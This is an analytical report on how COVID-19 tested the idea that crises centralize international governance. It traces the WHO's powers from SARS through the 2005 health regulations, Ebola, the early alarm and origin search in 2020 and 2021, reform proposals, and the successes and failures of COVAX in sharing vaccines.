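# COVID-19, the WHO Pandemic Agreement and the idea that crises centralize international governance

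## The idea that crises strengthen international bodies, and the WHO before 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. It began work in 1948, is based in Geneva, and had 194 member states just before the COVID-19 pandemic. The International Health Regulations (IHR), a set of binding rules, put it at the centre of the system through which countries warn each other of outbreaks. Global health therefore already had a central international body when COVID-19 spread across the world in 2020. Governments later amended the IHR and, on 20 May 2025, adopted a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

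Those years are a test of the old expectation that shared disasters push states towards stronger common institutions. Centralization here means moving authority, information, money or exclusive responsibility from states and separate bodies to one international organization. Crisis-driven centralization is the hypothesis that a large shared disaster leads states to do this.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis assumes that a disaster convinces governments that none of them can cope alone, that they agree at least roughly on what went wrong, and that they then give a common body new powers that outlast the emergency. Any of these steps can fail. Governments may decide that they are better off relying on themselves, or disagree about who was to blame. They may give the body tasks without funding them, or take the powers back once the fear has passed.

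Whether crises strengthen international bodies matters to people who propose an international agency for artificial intelligence, because some of them expect governments to accept one only after a serious accident. The WHO already existed when COVID-19 began, so there is a record of how a crisis affected an international agency.

Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that international organizations can gain power abruptly and publicly in an emergency, which he calls an "authority leap". Political scientists had long described "mission creep", in which an organization's staff gradually widen its tasks, mostly out of governments' sight. In an authority leap, the organization goes beyond what its rules allow, defends the step as necessary, and meets little resistance because people are frightened. Kreuder-Sonnen identifies three such leaps.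 After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council imposed general anti-terrorism laws on every state, including the many that had not joined the treaty from which it took them. During the euro crisis, the European Central Bank became a lender of last resort to governments, a role it fairly clearly did not have under the European treaties. The third case is the WHO's conduct during the SARS outbreak of 2003.

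Kreuder-Sonnen argues that emergency powers tend to stay. The strongest states usually supported the expansion of authority and either use the new powers or benefit from them, so they have little reason to undo it. Formal change in an international organization also tends to require unanimity or a large majority, so a power that was hard to grant is also hard to remove. *WHO decides on the exception?*, an earlier article on the WHO by Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, takes the argument further with the idea of an "emergency trap", in which an organization that holds emergency powers faces fewer obstacles to treating further problems as emergencies and has more incentive to do so.

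In this theory, crises centralize authority only if the most powerful states consent or at least stay silent. Kreuder-Sonnen picked cases in which a leap had happened, because he wanted to show that the phenomenon exists. He grants that many cross-border crises produced no such leap and leaves open why. His work is therefore good evidence that crises can centralize authority, but not of how often they do. In his cases the emergency powers came first and formal approval came later, if at all, whereas in the popular version governments see the need and then delegate.

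"Stronger" is a vague word for an institution, which may gain in one respect and lose in another. Five measures make it more exact:

- Authority over states: what the body can decide that governments must obey, or must at least give reasons for ignoring.
- Independent access to information: whether it can learn of an event, publish what it knows and send its own investigators without the consent of the government concerned.
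- Secure money: how much of its income members owe it, and how much depends on donors who can withdraw their gifts or tie them to purposes of their own.
- Breadth of membership: how many states, and how many of the powerful ones, belong to it and accept its rules.
- Exclusive responsibility: whether the field has one central body, or several that share the work or compete for it.

### How the WHO works

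The World Health Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, meets once a year and decides on rules, treaties and the budget. It elects the Director-General, who runs the permanent staff, or Secretariat, and can serve up to two five-year terms.

The WHO has six regional offices between its Geneva headquarters and individual countries, for Africa, the Americas, South-East Asia, Europe, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific. The governments of each region choose their own regional director, who therefore depends on them at least as much as on the Director-General. The office for the Americas is older than the WHO and grew out of a bureau that countries in the Americas set up in 1902. Orders from Geneva have to pass through the regional offices before they reach a country, which can cause delays in an outbreak.

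The Assembly can make binding law in two ways. It can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it through their own domestic procedures. Before 2020 the Assembly had adopted only one such treaty, the tobacco convention of 2003. It can also adopt regulations. Under Article 22 of the WHO constitution, which the American Society of International Law's *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations* summarizes, regulations bind every member except those that notify the Director-General of a rejection or reservation within a set time. The founders limited regulations to a few technical subjects, the most important of which is the international spread of disease.

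The opt-out rule is one reason the WHO had almost no room to broaden its membership. According to the WHO overview page *International Health Regulations*, the regulations bind 196 countries, including all 194 WHO members.

The WHO was weaker in other areas. Compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, covered less than a fifth of its budget, and most of the rest came from voluntary contributions for purposes that the donors chose. It also shared its work with other organizations. Since the 1990s, governments and private foundations had set up separate bodies for AIDS, for childhood vaccines, and for financing work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Heath (2016) describes international institutions that both cooperate and compete with national authorities in responding to emergencies.

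### SARS and the rewriting of the regulations

International rules on epidemics go back to the cholera outbreaks of the 1830s and 1840s and to a conference in Paris in 1851. A century later the members of the new WHO replaced a patchwork of sanitary conventions with a single set of regulations, renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969. The regulations required a country to report certain diseases, and in return other countries had to keep their restrictions on its travel and trade below a fixed maximum. By the end of the twentieth century, the only diseases countries had to report were cholera, plague and yellow fever.

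Neither side kept the bargain well. Governments hid outbreaks for fear of losing trade, and their neighbours overreacted to those that became known. WHO's *Global Crises* (2002), a paper by the Secretariat team in charge of revising the rules, gives an estimate of 1.7 billion dollars for India's losses from the reaction to its 1994 plague outbreak. The Secretariat could do little about either problem. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that it could pass on only information that member states had approved, so each state could in effect veto news of its own outbreaks.

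Work on new rules began well before SARS. According to *International Health Regulations*, a background page by the health activist network People's Health Movement, the Assembly authorized a revision in 1995 and a draft circulated in 1998. *Global Crises*, which dates from the year SARS emerged but does not mention it, already describes most of the warning system that states later adopted. The drafters of the revision wanted to drop the list of three diseases and have countries report every "public health emergency of international concern". Their decision tree had four criteria: how serious the event was, how unexpected it was, how easily it could spread across borders, and how likely it was to lead to international restrictions. Each country was to have a contact point available around the clock. The WHO was to use unofficial reports, and governments were to answer its requests for verification.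 If a government stayed silent about an apparent emergency, the WHO was to inform the other governments and, if necessary, recommend measures.

All of this was a proposal, and the paper says so. Kreuder-Sonnen speaks of years of stagnant negotiations.

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China did not notify the WHO until February 2003 and took about two more months to let WHO epidemiologists into the province. The Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, acted without waiting for permission. The WHO declared SARS a worldwide threat and publicly criticized China. In April 2003 it advised travellers to postpone all but essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and over the following weeks it extended such warnings to a total of ten areas, including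 Toronto. The WHO had no legal mandate for these actions. China objected fiercely and at first withheld information, as the 1969 rules entitled it to do.

The outbreak ended within months, after 8,096 known infections and 774 deaths, and most governments gave the WHO much of the credit. They may have given it too much, because people with SARS were most infectious when they were already visibly ill, so isolating patients worked far better than it would against a virus that spreads before symptoms. But the success changed the negotiations, because the Secretariat could now point to the danger it had been describing since the 1990s and to a response that seemed to have worked. The Assembly adopted the revised regulations in May 2005, though according to Kreuder-Sonnen some governments agreed only grudgingly.

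Scholars soon read the new rules as a historic change. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe a lively debate over whether public health authority had moved from states to a level above them. Documents from before SARS make it hard to credit the crisis with the content of the rules, which officials had already worked out. SARS seems to have brought quick agreement on them. This is a narrower claim than "crises create strong institutions", and it holds only if a reform has already been worked out when the crisis comes.

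The politics were also unusually easy, because although the measures went against the wishes of China and Canada, every other powerful state benefited and lost nothing.

### The 2005 regulations, step by step

The new regulations took effect in June 2007 and replaced the list of three diseases with a procedure.

Each state keeps a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour, and must be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If an event meets any two of the four criteria from the earlier drafts, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. States must also report every case of a few diseases, such as smallpox, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza.

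If a government does not notify the WHO, the WHO may use other sources, such as press reports or messages from doctors. It must first ask the government concerned to verify the report. The government then has 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and to share the public health information it has. The WHO offers to help assess the danger. If the government declines and the risk is large enough to justify it, the WHO may tell other states what it knows.

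This was a real gain in independent information, since it ended the veto over publication, but it did not give the WHO a right to investigate. WHO staff can visit the site of an outbreak only if the host government agrees, and the regulations set no penalty for an answer that is late, incomplete or false.

When an event looks serious, the Director-General then convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, at least one of whom should be nominated by the affected state. That state may put its case to the committee. The committee advises on whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, which the regulations define as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General makes the decision and can declare an emergency even if the country where it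 began objects. Few officials of any international body have comparable power. The regulations provided for only one level of emergency until amendments in 2024 added a higher one.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example on airport screening or travel restrictions. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. They are not binding, but Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, called the declarations and recommendations "de facto authoritative points of reference" for containment efforts. Health ministers can cite the recommendations to defend their decisions at home and face pressure to explain any departure from them.

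Article 43 of the International Health Regulations lets states take additional health measures of their own, which *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) treats as an exercise of their sovereignty. A measure must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and it must not restrict international traffic more than a reasonable alternative that would protect people equally well. A government that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than a day, must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The WHO may then ask it to reconsider, but the regulations provide no sanction if the government refuses, and arbitration takes place only between states that have accepted it.

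This left governments' reluctance to report outbreaks, the oldest problem in the field, largely unchanged. The WHO had argued in *Global Crises* that governments would report more readily if they had some assurance about the consequences for their trade and tourism. Article 43 gives no such assurance. If a country reports promptly, as the rules require, its neighbours may still close their borders the next day.

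The regulations require every state to build up the laboratories, surveillance and trained staff needed for early detection, but they created no fund to pay for them. Most states missed the original 2012 deadline.

### Ebola and the reforms of 2015 and 2016

The WHO used its new powers in the 2009 influenza pandemic and had little difficulty raising the alarm. It did much worse in the West African Ebola epidemic. Guinea confirmed the outbreak in March 2014, and the disease soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not declare an emergency until 8 August, more than four months after Guinea confirmed the outbreak. The epidemic killed over 11,000 people.

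Kreuder-Sonnen mentions the WHO's 2014 Ebola response in a single line, as a famous failure to live up to expectations, but it is a difficult case for his theory. The WHO hesitated in 2014 even though it had the legal authority it had lacked when it acted boldly in 2003, so a lack of legal powers evidently wasn't the problem. The Assembly had cut the budget for outbreaks and crises roughly in half for 2014 and 2015, and headquarters and the African regional office divided responsibility in a way that slowed both.

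In September 2014 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, set up a separate mission to run the response, the UN's first for a health emergency. The immediate effect of the crisis was therefore to reduce the WHO's exclusive responsibility. Governments also made free use of their discretion under Article 43. Canada and Australia, among others, stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries, although the WHO had advised against general travel bans.

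Reform followed quickly. In May 2015 the Assembly created a Contingency Fund for Emergencies, with a target of 100 million dollars, so that the WHO could send people and supplies in the first days of an outbreak without first appealing to donors. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise* records that, at the same Assembly, the Director-General presented a strategy for a Global Health Emergency Workforce, meaning all the people whom the WHO and its partners could deploy at short notice. The WHO Health Emergencies Programme followed in 2016, with one budget and one line of command from Geneva through the regional offices into countries. The WHO, until then mainly an adviser and setter of standards, now had a standing operational arm, which was still in place when COVID-19 appeared.

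The response to Ebola thus fits part of the hypothesis. The epidemic exposed a failure, governments agreed on the remedy within about two years, and the new structures lasted. These structures required little of the governments that approved them, because they changed how the WHO ran its own affairs and took nothing away from its members. The fund and much of the programme depended on voluntary contributions. Between 2005 and the COVID-19 pandemic, the Assembly amended the regulations only once, to change how long a yellow fever vaccination remains valid. In 2019, governments were as free to delay a report, refuse a visit or close a border as they had been before Ebola.

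Some of the new capacity went to institutions other than the WHO. The World Bank designed its own facility to finance pandemic response. In 2017 a group of governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an independent body that funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases.

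## Raising the alarm and investigating: what the WHO could do, and the criticism it drew

In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, began seeing patients with unexplained pneumonia. The 2005 regulations had given the WHO better ways to learn of such an outbreak than it had during SARS, and the next ten weeks showed how well they worked.

Much of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from a review that the World Health Assembly requested in May 2020. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead it. Their Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published its report, *COVID-19*, in 2021. The panel's 13 members and their staff interviewed officials in China and elsewhere, read internal WHO documents and correspondence, held 15 round tables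 with experts, and compared the policies of 28 countries with low, middling and high death rates. They also compiled a verified chronology up to the end of March 2020. The panel owed its appointment to Tedros, whose conduct it was examining, and one member, Zhong Nanshan, had advised the Chinese government on the outbreak. The panel said that it did not intend to assign blame. Few people dispute the main dates in its chronology, however, and the argument is over what the WHO should have done at each of them.

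### From the first signals to the word "pandemic"

On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia cases linked to the Huanan Seafood Market. The notices leaked online, and by the next day the news had reached the WHO by three routes. Taiwan's disease control agency had seen press reports and emailed the WHO to ask for more information. The WHO's system for scanning open sources picked up a machine translation of a Chinese article on ProMED, a US-based service that circulates outbreak news. The WHO's office in China also found a bulletin on the commission's website that described 27 cases.

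None of these was a notification from the Chinese government. In its first public timeline, published in April 2020, WHO (2020) wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cases. In June, WHO (2020) replaced this with a fuller chronology, in which WHO staff found the commission's statement on a website. The difference matters because the later account shows that the WHO's power to act on unofficial sources, which it gained after SARS, had worked within about a day.

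The WHO then did what the regulations required. It asked China for information on 1 January, repeated the request on 2 January and formally demanded verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases. Whether China met the 24-hour limit depends on which request it is counted from. On 5 January the WHO alerted all governments through a restricted channel and published its first public notice. Police in Wuhan had meanwhile reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had written to colleagues about the new disease, for spreading "false rumours", according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*.

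After that the WHO depended on what China chose to share, because it had no samples of its own, no staff in Wuhan and no right to send anyone uninvited. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, and a laboratory in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to an international database on 5 January. No sequence became public until 11 January.

The most important unknown was whether the virus spread from person to person. On 14 January a WHO official told reporters that limited human-to-human spread was "certainly possible", but the WHO wrote on Twitter the same day that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of it. According to the Lowy Institute, China's national health officials warned that day in a closed conference call of a major public health event. The WHO was therefore passing on a more reassuring account than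 senior Chinese officials were giving each other.

Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January, and Japan reported another within three days. China agreed on 15 January to a WHO visit, and staff from the WHO's offices in Beijing and Manila spent 20 and 21 January in Wuhan. They could reveal little new about whether the virus spread between people, because the WHO's regional office had announced signs of limited human-to-human transmission on 19 January. Chinese experts confirmed such transmission on national television the next day, adding that health workers were among the infected.

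Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January. Its 15 experts could not reach a conclusion, and when they met again on 23 January they were evenly split. Several thought they had too little information to support declaring an emergency, and there was no intermediate level of alert. That day China locked down Wuhan, where the authorities had by then reported 830 cases and 25 deaths. Tedros accepted the committee's advice and did not declare an emergency.

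Tedros then flew to Beijing, where he met President Xi Jinping on 28 January. He asked China to share biological material, and the two agreed that an international team of scientists should visit. Two days later the committee changed its advice, and Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern. Outside China there were 98 known cases in 18 countries, and the virus had passed between people in four of them. The committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases quickly and traced contacts. It did not recommend travel restrictions.

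Although the Chinese president had agreed to the expert mission, the WHO had to wait until 9 February for final approval. The team of 25 Chinese and foreign specialists worked from 16 to 24 February. Only some of them went to Wuhan, to see how China was controlling the disease and treating patients, not to look for its source.

As the virus spread in February, more and more people urged the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic. Tedros did so on 11 March, when 118,000 cases had been reported in 114 countries. The regulations did not use the word, so calling it a pandemic gave him no new powers and governments no new duties, but many governments took serious action only then.

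### The charges against the WHO

When the US government completed its withdrawal from the WHO on 22 January 2026, it set out its complaints in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (CDC, 2026), a statement by the US health and state departments. The statement says the WHO declared both an emergency and a pandemic too late, losing the world "critical weeks". It also says the WHO's leaders praised China's response despite evidence that China was underreporting cases and suppressing information, played down the risk from people without symptoms, and were slow to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. In a joint statement published by HHS, the US health department, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. went further and accused the WHO of obstructing the sharing of information that could have saved American lives.

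The Independent Panel partly agrees about the emergency declaration. It thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days before Tedros declared an emergency. The committee's split does not fully excuse him, because the regulations leave the decision to the Director-General. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox even though the committee on that outbreak was also divided. The delay in January 2020 was therefore a failure of judgement, but it was partly due to limited information, and the WHO had no power to obtain better information.

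Those eight days probably made little difference. The panel says that only a minority of governments took comprehensive measures after 30 January, and it calls February 2020 "a lost month". It attributes their inaction to not sufficiently appreciating the threat or knowing how to respond, and to a sense that waiting was less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Governments that did not act on an emergency declaration on 30 January would probably not have acted on one on 23 January either. The complaint about the word "pandemic" is weaker in law, since the WHO had already declared an emergency, which was the only formal alarm it had. The complaint has some force in practice, because governments did act after 11 March. But by then many also had widespread infections and filling hospitals, so nobody can tell how much the word itself contributed.

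The WHO alerted every government within five days of the first signal, which does not fit the accusation that it obstructed information. The panel describes its early work in spreading the alert as "rapid and assiduous". Its mistake was in how it presented uncertainty about whether the virus passed between people. The panel argues that the WHO could have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus would do so until the evidence showed otherwise. The WHO needed no new legal power to say that. The panel also blames the regulations, calling them a conservative instrument whose steps for verification and confidentiality slow action. Both explanations seem partly right, since the rules encouraged caution but did not require it.

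When Tedros declared the emergency, he said that China was in many ways setting a new standard for outbreak response. He was then asking China for samples and for access for a team of experts, and he could compel neither, so he had good reason to be polite. But his praise went well beyond politeness, and he got little in return. The mission started almost three weeks after his meeting with Xi and did not investigate the origin of the outbreak. His predecessor Brundtland had criticized China publicly during SARS, so a Director-General could choose differently. The panel does not judge the praise directly, but it proposes that Directors-General serve a single seven-year term, which would free them from seeking governments' votes for re-election.

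The two scientific charges have less to do with China. The first concerns infection without symptoms. The Secretariat told the WHO's Executive Board on 4 February that people who felt well might shed the virus, but that studies still had to show how often this happened and whether it led to further infections. "Downplayed" is a harsh word for that, but the caution did harm, because early testing outside China focused on people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, and so was bound to miss much of the spread. The WHO did worse on the second charge, which concerns airborne transmission. It told the public on Twitter in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, and did not state plainly until 2021 that the virus could spread through the air over longer distances. Neither the regulations nor any government prevented an earlier correction, so a stronger legal mandate would not have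 brought one about.

Most governments disregarded the WHO's advice on travel. The United States announced on 31 January that it would refuse entry to most foreign nationals who had recently been in China, and by April most countries had closed or restricted their borders. The WHO could not stop them, because Article 43 leaves such measures to states, and it is debatable whether it should have wanted to. The panel describes a system that puts more emphasis on preventing unjustified restrictions than on getting countries to contain a disease, and the regulations set no duty to act once an emergency has begun. The travel bans of 2020 must have strengthened governments' long-standing reluctance to report outbreaks.

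### The search for the origin of the virus

The WHO fared worse when it tried to find out where SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, had come from. In the first weeks of 2020 it could draw on press reports, foreign cases and a published genome, but most of the evidence on the virus's origin was in China, much of it in the files of Chinese hospitals, laboratories and authorities.

The Assembly called for a search for the source of the virus in May 2020. The WHO and China agreed on the terms of a mission in July, and the field visit to Wuhan ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. The foreign experts worked with Chinese colleagues and relied on data that Chinese institutions had gathered. They learned of 174 patients who fell ill in December 2019, about a third of them with a link to the Huanan market and nearly half with no known exposure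 to any market. The joint report of March 2021 did not identify the source. It rated a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, but Tedros said the day it was published that this possibility needed further investigation.

The mission had also recommended that Chinese and foreign laboratories test stored blood from Wuhan for signs of earlier infection, along with a second review of about 76,000 medical files and research into the farms and traders that had supplied the market. Chinese scientists tested 43,850 blood samples taken before 2020 and reported no antibodies to the virus. Outsiders have seen much less of the research on the animal trade.

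In November 2021 Tedros set up a standing body of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). It met 52 times. In June 2025 WHO published the group's findings, which vary by hypothesis, as the *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*.

SAGO judged that most of the published scientific evidence supports a natural origin, in which the virus passed from bats to people directly or through another animal. Swabs from some market stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. That does not prove the animals were infected, and people may equally have brought the virus to the market. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or identified an intermediate host. SAGO found no new support for the idea, which Chinese officials had promoted, that frozen goods from abroad carried the virus into Wuhan. It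 could neither rule out nor confirm a laboratory accident because it lacked the information to assess one.

According to WHO (2025), China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detailed information on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. The WHO had also asked for the health records of laboratory staff. SAGO had no raw data from any source. It had also asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind their governments' own reports on the virus's origin, but had not received everything it needed.

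The US statement of January 2026 is right that China withheld this material, but its claim that the WHO's report "rejected" the possibility that scientists created the virus is less accurate. SAGO found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution, and it promised to look again if such evidence appeared. Almost all the US intelligence agencies, whose assessments SAGO reviewed, agreed that the virus was not genetically engineered, though they disagreed about whether it came from a laboratory accident.

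The group's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked the WHO not to list them as authors, as did a fourth member, who resigned two weeks before publication. In February 2026, 23 of the 27 original members summarized the findings in *COVID's origins*, written for the journal *Nature*, and repeated that the question remains open without more data. The news agency IPS (2025) reported wide criticism that the group had found nothing new, and blamed much of this on the missing Chinese data.

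A right of immediate access would have helped only partly. The authorities in Wuhan closed and cleaned the market between 31 December 2019 and 1 January 2020, just as the WHO was first hearing of the outbreak, and traders had probably removed many of the animals before anyone could test them. No inspector could have arrived in time to prevent this, whatever their legal rights. Earlier access would have been more useful for detecting human-to-human transmission, because foreign experts in Wuhan's hospitals in the first week of January might have noticed the infected staff two weeks before China announced them. Patient records and laboratory files lasted long enough for investigators to examine, but a government determined to withhold them can do so despite a duty to share them, unless it faces consequences for refusing.

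### What the reviewers proposed

The Independent Panel followed at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that had produced 16 reports on pandemic preparedness since the influenza pandemic of 2009. Governments had never carried out most of their recommendations. The panel concluded that no coalition had been strong enough to push through a full package of reforms. It hoped that COVID-19 would create one, and called the pandemic "the 21st century's Chernobyl moment". It wanted governments to adopt a framework convention on pandemics within six months, while their determination was at its peak. The panel thus based its political strategy on the idea that crises centralize international governance, and it worried that the opportunity would not last.

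The panel proposed sharing the work between the WHO and several new bodies. A Global Health Threats Council, led by presidents and prime ministers and with its membership endorsed by the UN General Assembly, would keep pandemics on the political agenda between emergencies and hold governments to their promises. It would also direct the money from a new financing facility, which was to raise 5 to 10 billion dollars a year for preparedness and be able to pay out 50 to 100 billion at short notice in a pandemic. The panel also proposed a permanent international platform for vaccines, tests and treatments, and thought the WHO should usually not buy or deliver supplies. Under this plan, the WHO would have had more authority and independence but a narrower range of tasks.

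The IHR review committee, a group of experts that Tedros convened under the regulations, reviewed only the regulations and reported to the same Assembly in May 2021. It was more satisfied with the existing rules than the panel was. It thought most of the provisions were sound but that many governments had applied them only in part, did not know them well enough or had deliberately ignored them. It therefore put more weight on compliance. It also suggested a formal notice for events that call for urgent action but are not yet emergencies. Such a notice would have given a middle option to the experts advising on the alarm in January 2020, who could only choose between a full alarm and none.

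The two reviews disagreed about how much of the law needed to change. Neither offered a convincing way to make a powerful state comply if it preferred not to. Between them they asked for these powers and safeguards:

- Publication: the WHO may release information about a dangerous outbreak at once, without the consent of the government concerned.
- Access: its experts may visit outbreak sites at short notice, with standing visas, and receive samples.
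- Alarm: the Director-General declares emergencies on a precautionary basis and by published criteria, and has a lower level of alert for events that fall short of one.
- Scrutiny: other countries regularly review how well each state has prepared.
- Independence: the Director-General serves one seven-year term, and compulsory dues cover two-thirds of the WHO's base budget.

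## Sharing vaccines: COVAX and vaccine nationalism

The first COVID-19 vaccination outside a clinical trial took place on 8 December 2020, less than a year after the WHO first heard of the disease. For most of 2021, factories could not make enough doses for everyone who wanted one. COVAX, a scheme for sharing doses, had existed since April 2020, and nearly every government eventually took part. Most governments that could afford it also practised vaccine nationalism, meaning they secured doses for their own people first by buying in advance or limiting exports.

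### The design of COVAX

Four organizations led COVAX. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations paid for research and early manufacturing. Gavi, an alliance that buys childhood vaccines for poorer countries, raised the money and signed the contracts with manufacturers. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought and shipped the doses. The WHO assessed the vaccines, advised on who should get them first, and drew up the rule for dividing them among countries. The WHO therefore influenced who got vaccines, but Gavi held the contracts and most of the money.

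Gavi planned to sign contracts before anyone knew which vaccines worked, so that companies could expand production while trials were still running. Rich countries were to pay for their own doses. In *The COVAX facility*, a brochure from mid-2020, Gavi asked them to promise by the end of August to buy enough for 20 per cent of their population, and to pay part of the price upfront. Gavi advertised this as an "insurance policy". Historically, about 7 per cent of vaccines that had not yet reached human trials succeeded, compared with 17 per cent of those that had reached them. At 17 per cent, a government that ordered only one vaccine would probably not get one that worked. A pool of nine such vaccines would contain at least one success about four times in five, if their chances were independent.

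Donors were to pay for vaccines for 92 poorer economies through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. These economies would get their vaccines under the same contracts as rich countries, whose orders would give Gavi more bargaining power with manufacturers.

The rule for dividing the doses had two phases. In the first, every country was to receive doses in proportion to its population, starting with enough for about 3 per cent, roughly its health and care workers, and continuing until it had enough for 20 per cent. The WHO expected that share to cover most health workers, older people and people with dangerous underlying conditions. In the second, if vaccines were still very scarce, countries with worse outbreaks and weaker health systems would get theirs faster. The difference would be weeks, not months, according to the WHO's explainer for governments, *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX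 Facility Vaccines* (2020). A task force proposed each round of deliveries and an independent group checked it. COVAX kept back 5 per cent for refugees and others whom national programmes might miss. Each government decided whom to vaccinate.

Some ethicists objected that vaccine allocation should depend on need from the start, since a fixed share treated a country with almost no infections like one with overflowing hospitals. But the fixed share gave every government a reason to join, including rich ones with few cases. By September 2020, countries with 64 per cent of the world's population had signed up, though the Pulitzer Center noted that China and the United States had not. China joined in October, and the United States announced in January 2021 that it would join.

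### Where COVAX broke down

Members of COVAX remained free to buy vaccines elsewhere, and the richest had started doing so before it was ready. In May 2020 the US government promised AstraZeneca up to 1.2 billion dollars for 300 million doses. Britain, the European Union, Japan and others signed similar contracts, usually with several companies in case some vaccines failed. Canada reserved enough to vaccinate its population several times over. Most of the leading vaccines then worked. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), which the four lead organizations commissioned, reports that seven of the ten vaccines in COVAX's own portfolio had approval for manufacturing by mid-July 2021. Governments that had ordered from several companies now had far more doses on order than they needed, and little use for Gavi's insurance. Gavi had planned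 to send half of its supply to countries that paid for themselves. Its *COVAX update* (2021) shows that by June 2021 it expected at least three quarters to go to the poorer ones.

Money for those countries came late. On 19 February 2021, more than two months after the first vaccinations, Gavi (2021) announced 980 million euros from Germany, 500 million from the European Union and 2 billion dollars from the United States, with another 2 billion to follow. A manufacturer with a full order book in early 2021 could do little with a new order, however well funded. UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022* says that wealthy nations had bought much of the early supply while COVAX was still signing up members and raising money.

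COVAX also depended too heavily on one manufacturer. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, produced the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. Relying on this vaccine was reasonable because it was cheap and could be stored in an ordinary refrigerator. The first doses reached Ghana in late February 2021. In March a huge wave of infections began in India, and the Indian government held back exports so that the institute could supply Indians. COVAX had been counting on about 90 million doses from the institute for March and April. Deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November.

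The European Union and the United States also limited exports. From the end of January 2021, the EU required companies that had sold it vaccines in advance to get permission before exporting any. COVAX shipments were exempt, and the EU remained a large exporter, but in March Italy used the rule to block a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. The United States never formally banned exports, but its contracts and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gave federal orders priority over all others. Almost no American-made doses left the country in the first months. The same priority covered filters and other materials that foreign factories needed, and the head of the Serum Institute complained about this publicly in April.

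Governments with surplus doses began to donate them. According to Gavi's *COVAX key strategic issues*, they had pledged more than 660 million by about September 2021, and COVAX had supplied 110 million of these. Some doses arrived close to their expiry date, leaving health ministries little time to organize a campaign. Production problems at two suppliers, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, made the shortage worse. On 8 September, COVAX cut its forecast for the year by more than a quarter (Paton, 2021, *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target*). The number of doses delivered by then is in Healthcare Purchasing News, and the total for the year is in a source from 3ie, a research organization that supported an early evaluation of COVAX.

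| Date | Doses expected by the end of 2021 | Doses delivered so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 2 billion | none | *The COVAX facility* |
| June 2021 | about 1.9 billion | – | Paton |
| 8 September 2021 | 1.425 billion | 240 million | Healthcare Purchasing News |
| End of 2021 | – | close to 1 billion | 3ie |

Three quarters of the year's deliveries thus came in its last four months. On 8 December 2021, a year after the first vaccination, 68.8 per cent of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with 29.8 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 3.57 per cent in low-income countries (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*). Gavi (2022) nevertheless claimed to have exceeded its target of making enough vaccine available for 20 per cent of people in the donor-funded countries. That claim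 is about total supply, and Watson and colleagues found that in 41 of those countries fewer than 20 per cent of eligible people were fully vaccinated.

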